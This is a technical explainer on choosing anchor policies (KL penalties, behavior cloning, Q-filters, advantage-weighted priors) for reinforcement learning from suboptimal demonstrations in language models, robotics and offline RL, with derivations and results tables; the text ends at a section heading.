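# Choosing the anchor policy when demonstrations or supervised models are suboptimal

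## What an anchor is and how its faults reach the trained policy

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a policy by trying actions and making the rewarded ones more likely. In robotics and games, a policy chooses one action after another. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the prompt and, for most purposes, the whole response counts as a single action. Learning from reward alone is slow where success is rare, because a policy that never succeeds gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce. Most practical systems therefore begin with imitation and then use RL to improve on it.

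Imitation learning uses demonstrations, which are recordings of people or other policies doing the task. For language models, pretraining on a large body of text produces the base model, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses then turns it into the SFT model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and RL trains the language model to increase the reward model's score. This score is a proxy reward, so it may differ from true quality. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, the result of that check can replace the reward model's score.

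During the RL stage, developers usually keep the policy close to the demonstrations or to a model trained on them. Whatever they keep it close to is the anchor. Demonstrators make mistakes and annotators write mediocre answers, so an anchor made from their work pulls the policy back toward the same faults. How strongly it pulls, and toward which faults, depends on the method developers use to keep the policy close.

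### Two kinds of pull

Behavior cloning is plain supervised learning: find the policy under which the recorded actions are most likely. A behavior cloning (BC) term adds that loss to RL. With s for the situation and a for the recorded action, the loss is

L_BC(π) = − average over the dataset of log π(a | s)

and training maximizes the expected reward minus λ times this loss, where λ sets the strength. The dataset is the anchor, but the loss has a more definite target. Let μ be the behavior policy, the policy or mixture of people and policies that produced the data. With enough data,

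L_BC(π) = H(μ) + KL(μ ‖ π)

H(μ) is the entropy of the behavior policy, a constant as far as π is concerned. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the same identity for the SFT loss. So cloning a dataset means copying its behavior policy, each habit at the frequency it has in the data. If one demonstration in five drops the cup, a perfect clone drops the cup one time in five. (An imperfect clone may do worse, since small errors carry it into situations that no demonstration covers.)

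The KL penalty uses a network as the anchor, the reference model π_ref. In the form that Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, give for a prompt x and a response y, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where the average runs over the policy's own responses and β sets the strength. In practice the trainer samples a response from the current policy, computes its log-probability under both networks, and subtracts β times the difference from the reward. In tasks with many steps the penalty adds up along the whole trajectory.

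The BC term and the KL penalty take the two arguments of the KL in opposite orders, so they treat faults differently. The BC term averages over the data, so it penalizes a policy for *dropping* anything the demonstrators did, including mistakes. If the policy's probability of a recorded mistake goes to zero, the loss goes to infinity. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own output, so it penalizes the policy for *adding* what the reference hardly ever produces. Its penalty for dropping is small. A policy that discards the worst 60% of its reference's output and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL of only log(1/0.4), about 0.92 (logarithms are natural throughout). A policy that always gives a response to which the reference assigned a probability of one in a thousand has a KL of 6.9.

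Either pull leaves open what to pull toward. Five candidates recur in practice:

- the raw demonstrations, or a clone of them
- a filtered or weighted subset, in which good examples count for more
- the base model
- the SFT model, which Tang and colleagues describe as the usual choice and also the usual starting point of RL
- a reference that moves during training, either by periodic resets to a recent copy of the policy or as a running average of its weights

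A developer can also combine BC with a KL penalty by first cloning the demonstrations and then penalizing KL divergence from the clone during RL. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical paper, studies this recipe and points out that RLHF has much the same structure, with SFT as the cloning step.

### The policy that a KL penalty aims at

The objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, and the derivation is short enough to give in full. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Writing out the KL and collecting terms,

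E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. So let Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It is the reference with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training.

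Several things follow about faults. A response to which the anchor gives zero probability keeps zero probability, however good it is. Between two responses with equal reward, the anchor's proportions survive exactly, at every value of β. If the reward checks only the final answer, then among correct answers a habit of padding passes from the reference to the optimum untouched. Faults that the reward does register shrink by a factor that depends on β. With a reward gap of 0.6, the better response gains on the worse one by a factor of about 400 at β = 0.1, and by a factor of only 1.8 at β = 1. (Direct preference optimization rests on the same relation between odds, and repeated resets of the reference let successive tilts build up; both have sections of their own.)

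A better algorithm does not avoid this problem. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies the version with a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty, and the solution is the same tilted reference. The paper also proves that if a method stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best attainable reward, its policy has a KL divergence of at most αε from that solution, where α corresponds to 1/β. Unless α is very large, any method that gets close to the best reward within the budget therefore produces nearly the same policy.

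If the reward is pass or fail, then as β shrinks, π* approaches the reference with all failing outputs removed, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then drives training toward policies that repeat a few passing outputs, because those are the high-reward policies the network can reach. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

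### Falling short of a better policy

Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy, and let π_c be any comparison policy at all: the best demonstrator, say, or an ideal respondent. Since π* maximizes the penalized objective,

J(π*) − β KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ J(π_c) − β KL(π_c ‖ π_ref)

The KL on the left is never negative, so removing it keeps the inequality true:

J(π*) ≥ J(π_c) − β KL(π_c ‖ π_ref)

The optimum falls short of the comparison policy by at most β times the KL from that policy to the anchor. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives a version of this bound for tasks with many steps, in which the final policy's gap to the best possible policy is at most the expert's own gap, plus the remaining optimization error, plus the penalty coefficient times the KL from the expert to the clone. According to the paper, the same argument works for any prior policy, cloned or not, if the KL from a near-optimal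 policy to that prior is small enough.

The anchor's average reward enters the bound only by way of a special case. Choosing π_c = π_ref makes the KL zero, so the optimum is at least as good as the anchor, as judged by the reward that training uses. That is a floor. Everything above the floor depends on how much probability the anchor gives to what a better policy would do, in other words on its coverage. What the anchor does the rest of the time costs nothing extra. Suppose a tenth of the responses in a dataset come from a skilled writer and the reference reproduces the whole mixture faithfully. The KL from the skilled writer to the reference is then at most log 10, about 2.3, and at β = 0.1 the optimum trails the skilled writer by at most 0.23, no matter how poor the other nine tenths are. (This works because a language model conditions on everything written so far, so it can in effect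 continue in one writer's manner. A robot policy that sees only the current state may blend its demonstrators at every step, and the cost can then grow with the length of the task.)

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a stricter definition of coverage, based on how often a response from the target distribution is at least N times more likely under the target than under the model. The KL is the average log of that ratio, while the coverage measure depends on its tail. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the KL to the data kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the model that imitated the data better was not always the better one to sample from. For RL itself, they say only that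 some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

Even without a KL penalty, RL can reinforce only what it samples. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models for producing one movie quote. The rate at which Qwen2-7B produced the quote rose from 3.52% to 99.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10% and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. The models also differed in size, but the two small ones ended above 92% when fine-tuning before RL had raised their starting rates to 14% and 8%. Models trained beforehand to avoid the quote stayed at zero.

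A more detailed reward can make up for some of the missing coverage. On one competition mathematics problem, the success rate of Clay and colleagues' unmodified model rose from about 4% to 10% with a reward for the final answer alone, and to 92% when a judge gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. Even with partial credit, a model that started at 0% never reached the right answer. They also built the partial-credit reward around the problem's known solution, which is far more help than most training runs have.

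### Three responses, two anchors

In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. Anchor A almost always gives the middle response. Anchor B gives the worst response more than half the time and the best response one time in ten, so A has the higher average reward. The table gives the expected true reward of the exact optimum π* in each setting.

| | Anchor A | Anchor B |
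|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the responses worth 1, 0.6 and 0 | 0.001, 0.989, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Anchor's own mean reward | 0.594 | 0.28 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1, proxy scores the worst response 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1, proxy scores the worst response 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

At β = 0.1 the multipliers exp(r/β) are about 22,026, 403 and 1. Under A the best response starts so low that even the largest multiplier lifts it only to 5% of the total, compared with 95% under B. The bound ranks A and B correctly but is loose. With "always the best response" as the comparison policy, it guarantees at least 1 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.31 from A and 1 − 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.77 from B.

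At β = 1 the multipliers are 2.7, 1.8 and 1, which are too weak to reorder much, so the optimum stays near its anchor. The anchor's average then matters most, and A is better. The two anchors perform equally well near β = 0.46, so which one is better depends on the strength of the penalty.

The last two rows replace the true reward with a flawed proxy. When the proxy gives the worthless response 0.8, B loses nearly half its reward because it had put 60% of its probability on that response. A had put only 1% there and loses little, although its 0.58 is slightly below the 0.594 it had before training. Raising β to 1 does not help B, which ends at 0.28, where it started. Lowering β to 0.05 raises B to 0.90, but only because this proxy still ranks the best response first. When the proxy scores the worthless response 1.2, above the best one, a low β leaves both policies with very little reward.

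A BC term with the same coefficient gives quite different results on the same numbers. Its optimum is π(y) = λμ(y)/(ν − r(y)), where ν is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the true reward and λ = 0.1, demonstrations in B's proportions give about 0.91, and the worst response keeps 6% of the probability, against 0.03% under the KL penalty. Demonstrations in A's proportions give about 0.90, far above the 0.62 from the KL penalty, because a BC term does not penalize raising the probability of a rare response. The 0.90 somewhat overstates how well the BC term would do in practice, since it describes the exact optimum, and a policy that samples the best response once in a thousand tries may take very long to find it.

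### The anchor's separate jobs

*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how the reference can be viewed as a constraint, a regularizer or a shaping reward, which are three interpretations of the same formula. When choosing an anchor, it is more useful to ask what the developer needs it to do, and in the example the developer already needs it to do more than one thing.

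The bottom rows of the table concern keeping training where the reward is accurate. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, so it is reliable mainly on responses like those. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* makes this precise for an idealized version of RLHF in which the same clone generates the responses that people compare and serves as the reference. The penalty therefore keeps the policy near the data used to estimate the reward, and the method needs no separate correction for uncertainty. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and math that is easy to follow but gives badly wrong answers among the results of training without such restraint. For this purpose, an anchor should be close to the reward model's own data and put little probability on responses that the reward overrates. Anchor A serves this purpose well. The restraint is less necessary when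 a reliable program checks answers, which is how Lambert explains the shrinking role of KL penalties in training for reasoning.

Preserving existing abilities is a different task. RL on mathematics may damage a model's translation or general fluency, and the reward will not reflect the damage. Lambert reports an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked the KL between the initial and the trained policy (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the KL on the new task's prompts. This correlation across training runs does not prove that a penalty toward the initial model would preserve any given ability. It does suggest that a suitable anchor for this purpose is a model that still has the abilities, even if it is quite poor at the new task.

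An anchor can also steady the updates by preventing sudden large changes that leave the policy worse and the next batch of samples useless. An anchor used this way has to be recent, but it doesn't have to perform well. Lambert argues that in long tool-using tasks, drift between the policy being updated and the slightly older copy that generated the samples is more dangerous than distance from the initial model. In a recipe for terminal agents that he co-wrote, a small KL penalty toward the reference made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version left it out.

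These demands conflict most visibly in the SFT model. It usually sits close to the reward model's data, but the training that raised its score may have narrowed its range of outputs. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on mathematics through SFT and then RL. In one Llama3-8B series, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Repeating the same examples for more epochs kept improving the SFT model while making it a worse starting point for RL, and in some cases RL straight from the base model worked better. Success within a large number of attempts, which is close to a measure of coverage, predicted the score after RL better than the SFT score did. The study varied the starting model and did not isolate the KL anchor, so it is stronger evidence about how SFT affects coverage than about the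 effect of a KL penalty.

An anchor can even fail to steady training if it is too confident. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined clones that output a mean action and a variance, the standard design for continuous control. The variance was reasonable near the demonstrations but collapsed toward zero away from them, where it should have been high. The KL penalty includes the squared distance between the two mean actions divided by the clone's variance. In unfamiliar states, it therefore pulled the policy very hard toward actions that were little better than guesses, and the gradients grew without limit as the variance shrank. They argue that setting a minimum variance would keep the gradients from exploding but would still leave the policy pulled toward bad actions. They replaced the clone's network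 with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. Training became stable, and their method beat the leading methods of the time on locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks. The demonstrations came from experts, so the problem was how the clone behaved away from the data.

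## Robot learning from imperfect demonstrations

Robot demonstrations are often far from expert. A person steering an arm by remote control hesitates, overshoots and drops things, and a behavior cloning (BC) term copies these flaws along with the useful behavior. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to copy only the useful behavior. They trained a simulated arm to push, slide, lift and stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations they recorded in virtual reality. Later work has both built on their method and criticized it.

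### Cloning only the better actions

In its simplest form, the stacking task gives a reward only when every block is in place. Random movements rarely grasp a block, let alone stack several, so RL without demonstrations never succeeded.

The algorithm trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and for each state s it outputs a single action π(s). The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The actor learns to output actions with high Q-values. Each update also draws 128 demonstrated steps and adds a BC term to the actor's loss:

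L_BC = Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖²

Up to constants, this is the usual log-likelihood loss for a policy with fixed Gaussian noise. When two demonstrations take different actions in the same state, the loss is smallest at the average of those actions, which may be worse than either. Nair and colleagues point out that the plain loss also prevents the policy from getting much better than the demonstrations, because its pull toward them never weakens.

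Their remedy, the Q-filter, counts a demonstrated step only if

Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, π(s_i))

The left side minus the right is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the policy would do in the same state. The anchor is then a subset of the demonstrations. As the policy improves, fewer recorded actions beat its own, so the pull fades without a schedule. (Advantage-weighted cloning replaces this yes-or-no test with graded weights.)

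The table gives success rates in stacking. Each figure is the median across training runs of the best rate each run reached. The step reward gives credit for every block in place, and "resets" means that some training episodes start from a state partway through a demonstration.

| Blocks and reward | RL with filtered cloning | The same, with resets | Cloning alone | Cloning first, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
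| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – |

Cloning first and then switching to RL was no better than cloning alone. The critic started untrained, and its first updates destroyed what the actor had learned. In this setup, the demonstrations therefore had to keep acting as an anchor throughout training.

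The ablations support the BC term much more strongly than the filter. Without the BC term, training on three blocks took about twice as long, and the longer tasks never succeeded. Without the filter, training on three blocks was slower, but results on the longer tasks were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that suboptimal demonstrations do less harm on the longer tasks because the step reward gives a stronger signal. But they ran each method only twice for four and five blocks and once for six, so chance could explain the mixed results just as well.

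They claim in their abstract that the method "often ends up outperforming the demonstrator policy", but the evidence for this is uneven. On pushing, sliding and lifting, the trained policies did much better than policies cloned from the demonstrations, and in sliding only 7 of the 100 demonstrations had succeeded. For stacking, the paper gives no success rate for the demonstrator. The team threw away more than half of its recordings because the tower fell over, so the remaining demonstrations were better than the demonstrators' usual performance, and a human had already filtered the anchor before the critic did. With six blocks, the best policy succeeded 32% of the time in a single run, which is not evidence that it outperformed the demonstrator.

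### When the critic is wrong

The filter depends entirely on the critic, which is unreliable early in training. Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, identified two problems this causes. One is that the two Q-values are nearly equal to begin with. Nair and colleagues' arm acts 50 times a second, so a single action barely changes what happens next. The critic's error can easily exceed the true difference between the Q-values, and when it does, the filter accepts and rejects almost at random.

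The other problem is that the critic is biased and tends to rate the policy's own action above the demonstrated one even when the policy's action is worse. The actor is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, so it soon finds actions that the critic overrates, whereas the demonstrated actions were not chosen for their Q-values.

Bøhn and colleagues used handwritten controllers as guides instead of recorded human demonstrations, so they knew how good each guide was. One reached every pick-and-place goal, and another reached only 21% of the sliding goals. The standard filter allowed little imitation at the start, when it would have helped most, and later settled at accepting 30% to 50% of the guide's actions. The pattern was similar for good and bad guides.

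To correct this, they fit a separate value function to data from the guide and kept it fixed. The filter then led the policy to copy the perfect guide heavily and the weaker ones selectively, and to imitate less as it improved. Final success rose in pick-and-place but stayed the same in pushing and sliding, so better filtering did not always produce a better policy. They acknowledge that the fixed value function assumes the guide also carries out the rest of the task, so the filter may credit an action with something the guide would do several steps later.

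Other work identifies the Q-filter's on/off switching as a separate problem. *SCAPE* (2021) reports that the switching makes the gradients oscillate and can keep the policy from converging. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every result was worse with a Q-filter than with a smoothly decreasing cloning weight, which the paper attributes to both the abrupt switching and the critic's early errors. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so the filter drops a demonstrated action only if the policy's action looks better by a set margin.

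Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, addressed both problems by training several critics and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In one version, the weight on a demonstrated action is the estimated probability that it beats the policy's action:

p = Φ( (Q̄_demo − Q̄_policy) / √(σ²_demo + σ²_policy) )

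Here Q̄ and σ² are the mean and variance across the critics, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An action that leads by one unit of the combined uncertainty gets a weight of 0.84, and one that trails by the same amount gets 0.16. The second version gives no weight to actions that trail, and gives leading actions more weight the larger their lead is relative to the uncertainty.

On two-block stacking with 100 demonstrations, the ordinary Q-filter succeeded 4.8% of the time after 10 million steps of practice. A filter that used the average of several critics reached 14.4%, and the two graded versions reached 84% and 92%, so averaging alone explains little of the gain. Nair and colleagues' 99% is not comparable because it is the best rate in a run and comes from a different RL algorithm. In rotating a block with a robot hand, the second graded version scored lower than the filter with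 averaged critics, at 83.2% versus 85.6%.

When the critics disagree widely, the first version gives every demonstrated action about half weight, while the second gives it almost none. Both did well at stacking, so the experiments favor graded weights but don't settle how much to imitate under uncertainty. The second version also clearly surpassed the demonstrator on pushing, where it succeeded 98% of the time. Demonstrations for the tasks other than stacking succeeded between 20% and 86% of the time, depending on the task.

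A filter can also accept or reject whole demonstrations. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) runs a policy and uses its attempts to train a classifier that predicts success from the current state. It scores each demonstration by its average predicted success and discards those that score below the average for the policy's own attempts. Because the classifier learns from the robot's attempts, the filter can remove strategies that worked for the person but that the robot cannot carry out reliably.

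### What operator skill does to a clone

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested how much the demonstrator's skill matters before any RL. They recruited six people to control simulated arms with smartphones. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and the study labels their data "better", "okay" and "worse". On most tasks, each person gave 50 demonstrations. In the Can task the arm moves a can between bins, and in the harder Square task it fits a square nut onto a rod. The worse pair took about twice as long as the better pair, averaging 357 steps against 185 on Square.

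The table compares plain BC, which uses only the current state, with BC-RNN, a recurrent network that also uses recent history. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over the best checkpoint from each of three runs. The last row uses separate data from a single experienced operator.

| Demonstrations | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 better | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
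| 100 okay | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 worse | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 100 better and 100 okay | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| 200 from one experienced operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Plain BC scores 27 points lower on Can and 37 lower on Square when trained on the same number of demonstrations from the worse pair instead of the better pair. Whether to discard the worse pair's data depends on the network. Adding it to the better pair's data lowers plain BC on both tasks but raises BC-RNN from 66% to 73% on Square. Still, 200 good demonstrations would have been better than the mix.

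One plausible reason for the difference is that recent movements indicate which operator's style the network is continuing, so it is less likely to average a hesitant operator's actions with a fluent one's. Mandlekar and colleagues argue more generally that people do not act on the current observation alone. They also found that replacing BC-RNN's mixture of possible actions with a single predicted action significantly reduced its performance on the data from several operators. This result fits the averaging explanation but does not prove it.

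They also built a diagnostic dataset, for which an experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions on the Can task, one placing the can correctly and one throwing it out of reach. A perfect copy of that behavior would succeed half the time. Plain BC reached 64% and BC-RNN 70%, whereas BC-RNN is nearly perfect when trained on only 100 good demonstrations. Offline RL methods, which also learn from the rewards in the data, should have been able to distinguish the successes from the failures, but two standard ones scored 45% and 6%. Since the outcome of each recording was known, deleting the failures and training BC-RNN on the rest would have worked better than relying on the value functions these methods learned.

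### Good demonstrations, badly modeled

A KL penalty needs a probability for every action the robot might take, so it requires a fitted policy rather than the recordings themselves. This fitting causes the collapse in variance that Rudner and colleagues found. Maximum likelihood fits the clone's mean action μ₀(s) and standard deviation σ₀(s) to the recorded steps. The loss does not constrain σ₀ in states outside the recordings, and in their experiments σ₀ kept falling in those states during fitting.

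In one dimension, let the trained policy have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The KL divergence from it to the clone is

KL = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

As σ₀ shrinks, the logarithm falls slowly while the fraction grows as 1/σ₀². The gradient of the penalty with respect to μ is (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², so it grows at the same rate. Suppose the policy has σ = 0.1 and its mean action is 0.3 away from the clone's:

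| Clone's σ₀ | KL | Gradient with respect to μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 497 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | about 50,000 | 300,000 |

The gradient from the critic does not grow with these numbers, so at a small σ₀ the reward hardly affects the update. The σ² in the fraction also penalizes the policy for varying its actions, so the robot explores least in unfamiliar states, where it has the most to learn.

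Rudner and colleagues tested the effect of the variance separately from the effect of the mean. They took a clone whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance and fixed its variance at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the KL and the gradients grew, and training slowed or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

Several standard fixes did not solve the problem. Rewarding the clone for higher entropy produced isolated patches of high variance in arbitrary places. Penalizing large weights did not help either. Averaging several networks prevented the collapse only in some regions. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the gradient grows as 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀², but the policy still learned nothing useful on the two hand-manipulation tasks.

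The Gaussian process that they used instead compares each new state s with the recorded states S through a similarity function k, and its variance is

σ₀²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, S) k(S, S)⁻¹ k(S, s)

When s is unlike any recorded state, k(s, S) approaches zero and the variance returns to its initial value k(s, s). If that value is 1, the penalty is the one in the first row of the table, which is weak enough for the critic to outweigh easily. Near the demonstrations, the variance is small and the policy stays close to the expert.

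With 25 demonstrations of a robot hand opening a door, this method reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of practice. The strongest earlier method needed four times as many steps. In another test on this task, Rudner and colleagues gave every clone the Gaussian process's mean, which alone succeeds about 80% of the time, and changed only the variance. With variances from ordinary networks, ensembles or dropout, the trained policy never got above 20% and then got worse. With the Gaussian process's own variance, it came close to 100%. The exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective cannot score below its anchor, but gradient descent did not get near that optimum in the failed runs. The ordinary variances all had a floor of about 0.01, which was not enough to prevent these failures.

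On a simulated running task, the Gaussian process did as well with one demonstration as with fifteen. The main drawback is computation. With 15,000 recorded steps, one round of training on that task took 47 seconds instead of 12. The method also needs a useful measure of similarity between states, which is harder to define for camera images. The paper lists image input as a direction for further research.

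### One set of recordings, two anchors

A dataset and a model fitted to it are different anchors. Nair and colleagues' BC term acts only in recorded states, and the gradient of its squared error with respect to the action, 2(π(s) − a), is bounded because the actions are bounded. A KL penalty toward a clone acts in every state the robot visits. In unfamiliar states, the clone's network extrapolates both the target action and the strength of the pull, so both depend on the network's design. Mandlekar and colleagues trained two networks on the same 300 demonstrations of mixed skill for a two-arm task, and plain BC succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 65% for BC-RNN.

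A dataset has the faults of its demonstrators, so a developer can look for them in the recordings and filter them out. A policy cloned from the dataset can have further faults that don't appear in the recordings. To find those, the developer has to check the policy's actions and variance in states the demonstrators never visited.

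## Offline reinforcement learning on data of mixed quality

In offline RL, the algorithm has to produce a policy from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards, often left over from other projects, without trying any actions itself. This suits work where trial and error is slow or dangerous. The robots in the previous section could expose some of a critic's mistakes by trying overrated actions and getting poor results. An offline algorithm can't do this, so some kind of anchor is very hard to avoid, but logged data usually mix good behavior with a lot of bad.

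### Why a fixed dataset needs an anchor

The critic learns by making each value agree with its own estimate one step later. For a recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards, and a′ is an action sampled from the current policy. Everything here comes from the data except a′. If the data contain no example of a′ in s′, its value is an extrapolation by the network. As in robot learning, the policy ends up choosing actions that the critic overrates, and the update copies the error into the value of the step before.

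The critic's errors can accumulate into a large overestimate of value. Suppose each state offers ten equally good actions, and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.5, so a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value adds an average of 1.5 to the overestimate at every step. At γ = 0.99, the total can reach about 150.

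*Keep Doing What Worked* (Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a broken feedback loop. In ordinary RL, new experience corrects the inflated values, but a fixed dataset provides no new experience. The paper cites earlier work in which standard algorithms trained on fixed data did much worse than the policy that produced the data.

The usual remedy is to keep the policy near the recorded actions, because the critic was trained on them. For this purpose, the anchor only needs to identify which actions appear in the data. A KL penalty toward a clone also pulls the policy toward the proportions in which those actions appear, which is harmful when most of the data are poor.

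### A plain and a weighted model of the same data

Siegel and colleagues' algorithm alternates between fitting the critic and improving the policy. The improvement step maximizes the average Q-value while keeping the average KL(π ‖ π_prior) below a budget ε, where the prior π_prior is the anchor. The exact solution is the tilted reference from the first section, with Q-values as the reward and β set to meet the budget.

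They compared two priors. The plain behavior model is an ordinary clone, which maximizes

Σ log π_bm(a_t | s_t)

over the recorded steps. The advantage-weighted behavior model maximizes

Σ f(R_t − V(s_t)) log π_abm(a_t | s_t)

R_t is the sum of the rewards recorded from step t to the end of a short snippet, plus the critic's estimate for the state where the snippet ends. V(s_t) is the estimated value of the current policy, and f is 1 if R_t − V(s_t) is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A recorded action therefore counts only if R_t is at least as high as the current policy's estimated value. The weighted model covers nearly all the data at first and narrows as the policy improves. The Q-filter selects actions similarly, but uses only the critic's estimates. Using an exponential f instead made no significant difference.

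A plain clone can keep the policy from reaching the good action. Suppose half the recorded actions in some state are −1, half are +1, and only +1 suits the task. A Gaussian clone has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Siegel and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 with MPO, their main optimizer. Under that budget, a Gaussian policy that keeps the clone's standard deviation can shift its mean by only √0.2, about 0.45, which leaves it between the two actions. The weighted model drops the −1 examples, so its mean moves to +1.

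The first experiments used data from four simulated walking and running tasks. Five agents trained from scratch on each task, and the first 10,000 episodes of each run were stored. The data range from flailing to competent movement, and on the hopper some agents had learned an inferior way of jumping. The second set of experiments used a simulated arm with seven block tasks, from reaching for a block to stacking it on another and moving away. A single training run collected data for all seven, switching tasks at random between episodes.

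For stacking, much of the data therefore shows the arm competently performing some other task. Siegel and colleagues argue that this does more damage than random data, because a behavior model can't learn to predict noise but does learn a consistent habit of lifting the block when the task is to put it down.

The table gives average episode returns with MPO. "Alone" means running the prior itself as the policy.

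| Task | RL, no prior | Plain model alone | RL with plain model | Weighted model alone | RL with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 496 | 465 | 892 | 889 | 907 |
| Hopper | 599 | 237 | 454 | 455 | 539 |
| Quadruped | 466 | 399 | 711 | 733 | 787 |
| Walker | 892 | 685 | 818 | 836 | 843 |
| Arm: reach | 178 | 173 | 178 | 181 | 182 |
| Arm: place precisely | 65 | 47 | 111 | 106 | 126 |
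| Arm: stack | 18 | 20 | 87 | 79 | 110 |
| Arm: stack and leave | 0.2 | 3.5 | 54 | 47 | 78 |

The choice of anchor hardly matters for reaching. Every other task starts with reaching, so nearly all the data show similar behavior there. For stacking and leaving, replacing the plain model with the weighted anchor raises the final score from 54 to 78. The plain model's score poorly predicts how useful it is as an anchor. It scores 3.5 alone, but RL reaches 54 with it as the anchor and makes no progress without it.

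The evidence for weighting the prior comes mainly from the arm, where the recorded tasks conflict, and the walking and running tasks give weaker support. In Siegel and colleagues' table of final scores, MPO without any prior did best on both the hopper and the walker, although they describe the hopper in a figure caption as a task where ordinary RL fails and only the weighted prior succeeds. With a second optimizer, which follows the critic's gradient and had a budget of 0.2, both priors did better than no prior on all four tasks. However, the two priors differed by less than 5% on every task, and the plain one was slightly ahead on the cheetah. Weighting may matter more with MPO because it takes its 20 candidate actions in each state from the prior, so a broad prior wastes more of them.

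Siegel and colleagues also reused the arm's data for new tasks by computing new rewards for the old recordings. They trained policies to bring a block to the center or the corner, which no agent had been trying to do in those recordings. On a real arm, RL with the weighted prior relearned all seven tasks in under 12 hours from about two weeks of logs. They did not test the plain prior on the real arm because evaluation there was too expensive.

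### Reweighting and filtering the dataset

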